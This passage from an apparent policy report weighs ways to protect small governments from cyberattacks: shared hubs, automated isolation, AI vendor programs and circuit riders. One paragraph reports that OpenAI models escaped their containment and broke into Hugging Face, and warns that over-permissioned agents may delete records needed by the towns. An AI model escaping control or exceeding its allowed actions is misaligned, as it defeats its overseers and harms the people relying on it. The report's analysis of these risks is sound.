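| Domain blocking by an information-sharing center | Seconds, once a site is on the list | Almost nothing | Protects every user at once | None after the member changes one setting |
| Written warnings | About an hour to send; days to act on, if anyone does | Almost nothing | Reach everyone, but each member does its own work | None |
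| Protective software that a state buys for its towns | Seconds | $54 to $72 a year per computer | Keeps working, unless the software itself fails | Can isolate a computer, if the member allows it |
| Shared security operations center that may isolate computers | Minutes | Small | Can isolate at many agencies; cleanup falls behind | Isolate computers, lock accounts |
| Shared security operations center that may only call | Minutes in office hours, days over a weekend | Small | Calls pile up | Read alerts |
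| State cyber corps or National Guard | Hours to two weeks | Little until an attack, then a whole team | Runs out of people | Whatever the victim grants on the day |
| Mutual-aid compact | Days | Little until an attack, then the lender's wages | Lenders keep their staff | Whatever the victim grants on the day |
| Provider that runs members' networks | Minutes to half a day | Moderate | May be the cause | Full control |

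In the UK school intrusion, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds after a command failed. Wyoming's security chief, Miguel Penaranda, recalled an incident that spread from one machine to more than 300 within minutes (StateTech, *Wyoming CISO Uses AI to Speed Cyber Defense*, 2026). Domain blocking and protective software can match that pace because they act without waiting for a person. An analyst who is allowed to isolate a computer needs minutes, while one who is only allowed to call could wait 54 hours for an answer over a weekend. MS-ISAC notified 57 organizations in under an hour in March 2026, but each still had to fix its own problem. Südwestfalen-IT had full control of its members' systems, but it took about 12 hours to respond to the first alert because it came on a Sunday.

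Human responders take longer to arrive. State teams reached the worst-hit Texas towns within hours in 2019, but Jackson County had waited 13 days earlier that year. The rating for mutual aid is based on natural disasters, since there is little public record of towns lending one another technicians. Wyoming's protective software can quarantine a machine immediately, but calling in the state's response team starts with an intake form, according to Wyoming Enterprise Technology Services' *Cyber Assistance Response Effort (CARE) Team*. The state's homeland security office then arranges a call with the FBI, the National Guard, CISA and others.

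A block list costs about the same to run for 101 members as for 100. Adding a 101st member to a monitoring center mainly reduces the analyst time available to each of the others, by about nine seconds a day. Connecting the new member's records takes more work, but only once. Teams of people cost more with each town they help. Texas spent roughly $11,000 per victim in 2019, and lending four employees for two weeks could cost a town $33,600. A provider that runs whole networks also takes on more work with each town, because it has to support that town's own applications.

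When an attack hits dozens of agencies at once, isolating computers can stop it from spreading, but somebody still has to clean each one. A state corps would soon run out of teams, and neighboring agencies would probably keep their technicians for their own repairs. Shared software and shared providers can even cause many agencies to fail at once, as happened with the CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the attack on Südwestfalen-IT.

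Visiting helpers need access from whoever at the victim agency has the passwords. A monitoring center can settle its authority to act beforehand, as the Austin center does with members that choose automatic isolation. The provider has the most authority, which an attacker would gain by breaking into it.

### What governments have tried with AI

The Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced their pilot on September 3, 2026. According to the Center for Internet Security, participants will include state and local bodies and operators of essential services, chosen to vary in size, region and quality of security. They will use OpenAI's models to find, confirm, rank and help fix weaknesses. OpenAI will also provide training and hands-on help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot lasts six months. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*, OpenAI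 has not said how many agencies are in the first group. Neither partner had published results by early December.

The pilot is part of OpenAI's $1 billion offer of subsidized access, training and support for defenders around the world. OpenAI calls its security models and products "Daybreak." In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it says it wants defenders to use the subsidized access within six months. The expired federal grant program was the same size, but towns could spend its money on firewalls or contractors. OpenAI's offer mostly covers its own services, and banks and nonprofits can also apply.

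OpenAI has also made governments a longer-lasting offer, described in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments pay no license fee and half the usual price for use from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Every verified government body can use Daybreak Blue, which covers common defensive work. The more specialized Daybreak Red requires separate approval and costs the full price.

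In June 2026, Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in credits for its models, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Participants also get weekly training and support from Anthropic's engineers. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that the group is capped at 100 members. Despite that headline, StateScoop reports that the credits are for models anyone can buy, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and that the program is separate from the one that gives selected organizations access to Mythos.

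California and Texas have joined. The main result so far is Anthropic's report that one state's security team found more than 40 flaws in the state's systems within hours. The company did not say how serious the flaws were or how many the state has fixed. If each government received the full $100,000, $15 million would cover 150 of them, or about one in 600 of the country's local governments.

Texas also hosts Project Watershed 250, a six-month federal pilot for water utilities that began on August 31, 2026. Texas Cyber Command runs it with help from EPA and CISA, and thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, provide services, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Utilities get security assessments and hands-on help with fixes. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas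 to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, which does not give how many will take part. The pilot has no published results either.

Wyoming already uses AI-based protective software across its state government and many local ones. When describing the incident that reached more than 300 machines, Penaranda credited AI with quickly showing analysts how far the incident had spread. StateTech does not report whether the software also stopped it, so the case is better evidence of how fast incidents move than of how well the defense works.

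Wyoming's software acts on a town's behalf, while the offers from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly help people find and fix flaws. Finding flaws is most useful to a government that writes its own software. Quinlan reports that, according to Randy Rose, most of the flaws affecting states and localities are in products they bought or in free software. A town cannot rewrite its firewall's code, but it can close an exposed login page, change a password or install the maker's patch. OpenAI says water utilities used its models after the July attacks to review settings as well as code. Reviewing settings is closer to what a small agency needs, but OpenAI does not say how many utilities used the models this way.

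### One flaw, thirty members

A hypothetical example shows how much of its work a shared hub could automate. The hub monitors the networks of 100 agencies and helps fix the security problems it finds. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the maker of a popular firewall announces that a flaw in its remote-login page lets outsiders take control, and releases a patch.

1. **Finding affected members.** Software checks the hub's equipment list and finds 24 members with the firewall. A scan from outside finds four more. Two others have one that a contractor installed behind another device, and nobody remembers it. The search takes minutes, but only because somebody made the list beforehand.
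2. **Ranking them.** AI sorts the 28 by how exposed they are and what depends on them. An ambulance dispatch center whose login page faces the internet comes first, and a library that has turned the page off comes last. An analyst checks the order.
3. **Testing the patch.** Staff install it on a spare firewall with a copy of a member's settings, and software checks that phones and remote access still work. One test can cover every member with the same setup, while five different setups need five tests.
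4. **Applying it.** The hub needs an administrator's account and permission to interrupt the connection for about ten minutes. Twenty members have approved routine patches in advance, so the hub installs theirs between 2 and 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Staff have to call the other eight.
5. **Confirming the fix.** Software checks the version and tests, without doing damage, whether the flaw still works. It also searches older records for signs of a break-in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. If it finds any, the member needs people.

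By 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 of the 30 affected members have the patch. Eight are waiting for a conversation, and two don't know they have a problem. The dispatch center ranked first but may be among the last to get the patch, because it understandably wants to choose when to install it. The hub could call the center on Monday morning and turn off the exposed login page until then, but turning off the page also requires permission.

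People remain the bottleneck even if AI does most of the technical work. Suppose finding, ranking, testing and confirming take 16 hours of staff time without AI and two with it, and each call to a member takes 20 minutes. The hours for one flaw would be:

| | Staff call all 28 members | Staff call only eight |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 25.3 | 18.7 |
| With AI | 11.3 | 4.7 |

In this example, AI saves more time than advance permission, but the hub needs both to deal with a flaw in less than one person's working day. That matters because, by Rose's figures, about 55 practically exploitable flaws a day became public in October 2026. If one in 50 affects something the members use, the hub has roughly one to deal with every day. The hours don't include time spent waiting for people who don't call back.

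Members will also have to accept more interruptions. Rose and other experts at the Center for Internet Security told state and local governments to expect more downtime for maintenance and to treat outages as a "new normal". They also advised having a backup way to communicate. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage cut many government organizations off from email and, in some cases, from Teams. A hub that asks for permission only by email could not have reached them, so hubs also need members' current phone numbers.

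### How much may the software do alone?

A hub's contract could let it install tested patches during a set period each night and close an exposed login page in an emergency, in addition to isolating office computers. The contract should specify who pays if the hub makes a mistake and how a town can reverse a change when the hub's staff are busy elsewhere.

Many towns will want to keep some control. Jason Strohbehn, Wyoming's deputy security chief, said the state wanted to protect cities and counties while leaving them "the autonomy to operate independently", according to a CrowdStrike customer story. Towns can give the hub advance permission and still keep some control if each chooses which computers the hub may act on, though many would first have to list their computers.

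Occasional mistakes by software that isolates computers are affordable. If it wrongly isolated four of the nearly 40,000 computers at Angelo State's center every day, and each mistake cost $50, the total would be $73,000 a year, less than a single attack can cost.

A mistake repeated everywhere at once is much more dangerous. If a faulty rule matched a harmless program on all 40,000 computers, the same calculation gives a loss of $2 million in the first hour. If those computers included dispatch desks, the disruption to dispatch would be worse than the lost work. The hub could require a person to approve any action that affects more than, say, five agencies in an hour. But a real common shock would also produce the same alert from many members at once, and a delay would then help the attacker. Somebody on duty has to be able to tell a faulty rule from an attack quickly, which is a strong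 reason to keep experienced analysts on the night shift.

AI agents add another risk because they choose their own steps. StateTech's *When AI Agents Go Too Far* (2026) warns that agents with excessive permissions can pursue poorly defined goals in ways leaders never intended. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A hub can reduce this risk by giving its software a short list of allowed actions, such as isolating a computer, instead of a general administrator's account. Otherwise, an agent told only to "remove the threat" might delete records that the town needs.

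### Better tools or more people?

Christian Napier, Utah's director of AI, says in *Cyber in the AI Era* (Kinkade and Knell, 2026) that security work without AI is "just impossible" because the state's tools examine far more traffic than a person could. Penaranda calls AI a "force multiplier" that helps analysts without replacing them. When a security job opens up, Wyoming's managers ask which of its tasks they could automate.

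The argument is convincing for a state or a shared center, which has analysts whose work AI can multiply, but much weaker for an agency without analysts. Rose told Axios (*AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, 2026) that the person in charge of technology might also be the school nurse, or the town clerk's grandson. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that adding AI to poor security produces "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve". Some state and local bodies are not rushing to get the strongest models because they could not act on the models' findings.

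Ann Cleaveland of UC Berkeley argues that free tools and credits cannot solve a problem that is mainly about people, because small organizations will not find time to install updates, let alone train AI agents to defend them. She proposes more volunteers, stronger links between them and public services, and more security knowledge within communities. She also wants shared hubs that sell lasting support below the market price and get early access to defensive models from AI companies. The hubs would reach members partly through "circuit riders", specialists who travel from one small organization to the next, as federally funded technicians have long done for water systems.

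Cleaveland is right about tools that only list problems. But domain blocking and automatic isolation need no local staff once somebody has set them up, so some free tools can help the smallest bodies. The coaching study she cites is weak support for hands-on help, since its completion rates do not match its other numbers. The patching example supports her case better, as does Texas in 2019, where someone who knew the town's systems had to be involved.

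OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept part of this argument. OpenAI writes that access is useful only with training and support, and both companies offer some. However, their programs help agencies that apply, and agencies with no staff are the least likely to do so. A hub could apply once for all its members. Texas Cyber Command could do this because it has joined Anthropic's program and oversees the regional centers, but it has not announced that members of those centers will benefit.

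Early access is probably the least important part of Cleaveland's proposal for now. Small agencies mostly need help with known flaws, weak logins and exposed equipment, and models open to any verified government are good enough for much of that work. Since she wrote in June, OpenAI has opened Daybreak Blue to all such governments. Early access would still let a hub's analysts practice before attackers have a model of similar strength. Money for people is harder to find. Giving each of the country's 91,438 local governments two days of a circuit rider's time a year would take about 914 riders, if each worked 200 days. At the median analyst's wage, they would cost $118 million a year before travel and benefits. That is more than the last round of federal grants, but less than half of what Congress provided for them in an average year.

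Two days would be enough to list a small town's equipment, turn on a second login step and sign the agreements that let a hub act, but not to replace old pump controllers. The estimate also assumes that the country could find 914 specialists willing to drive between rural towns for an average wage, which is doubtful. AI may help most here by letting less experienced people do the visits, with a specialist at the hub to answer hard questions.

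### If the supplier stops, or says no

A hub that depends on one AI model can lose it without warning. On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended them for every customer to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. More than a hundred technology and security executives, who had a commercial interest, protested that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. A hub that used one of those models to sort its alerts would have had to switch to another the same day.

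A supplier can also be caught up in political disputes. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) reports that California agreed in June 2026 to give its agencies and local governments half-price access to Claude while the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The deal includes free training and technical help for cities and counties, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). It covers government work in general and does not focus on security.

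Safeguards can also prevent a model from helping defenders, because analyzing an attack can look a lot like planning one. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because the safeguards on American models got in the way. A hub should therefore get its staff verified for the companies' defensive programs before it has an incident, and keep a second model ready, ideally one it can run on its own computers. This would be a small burden for a hub but an unreasonable one for a town.

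Protective software creates a similar dependence. When Wyoming can't use a CrowdStrike product for a security need, it requires the tool it chooses instead to work well with CrowdStrike, according to Strohbehn. That makes CrowdStrike harder to leave if prices rise. Public bodies could negotiate a fixed price for several years and the right to take their security records with them if they switch suppliers.

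### Who gets the strongest models?

In May 2026, security officials from more than a dozen states asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to include them in tests of new models. Anthropic was then giving Mythos mainly to organizations whose failure could do enormous harm, a standard that a water system with 600 customers would not meet. When Anthropic added about 150 partners, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

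The choice is defensible because many partners make software that small agencies use. One fix from a firewall maker can protect thousands of towns. When a company hosts the software itself, as with Canvas, the fix reaches every school without any work by the schools. Otherwise, each town has to install the patch. Giving the strongest models to software makers first therefore helps small agencies most when those agencies also have a hub that can install the patches.

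In August 2026, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 by offering its security abilities through other companies' products, and announced $35 million in credits for people who maintain free software, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). If a state already buys one of those products to protect its towns, the towns could benefit from a stronger model without applying for anything.
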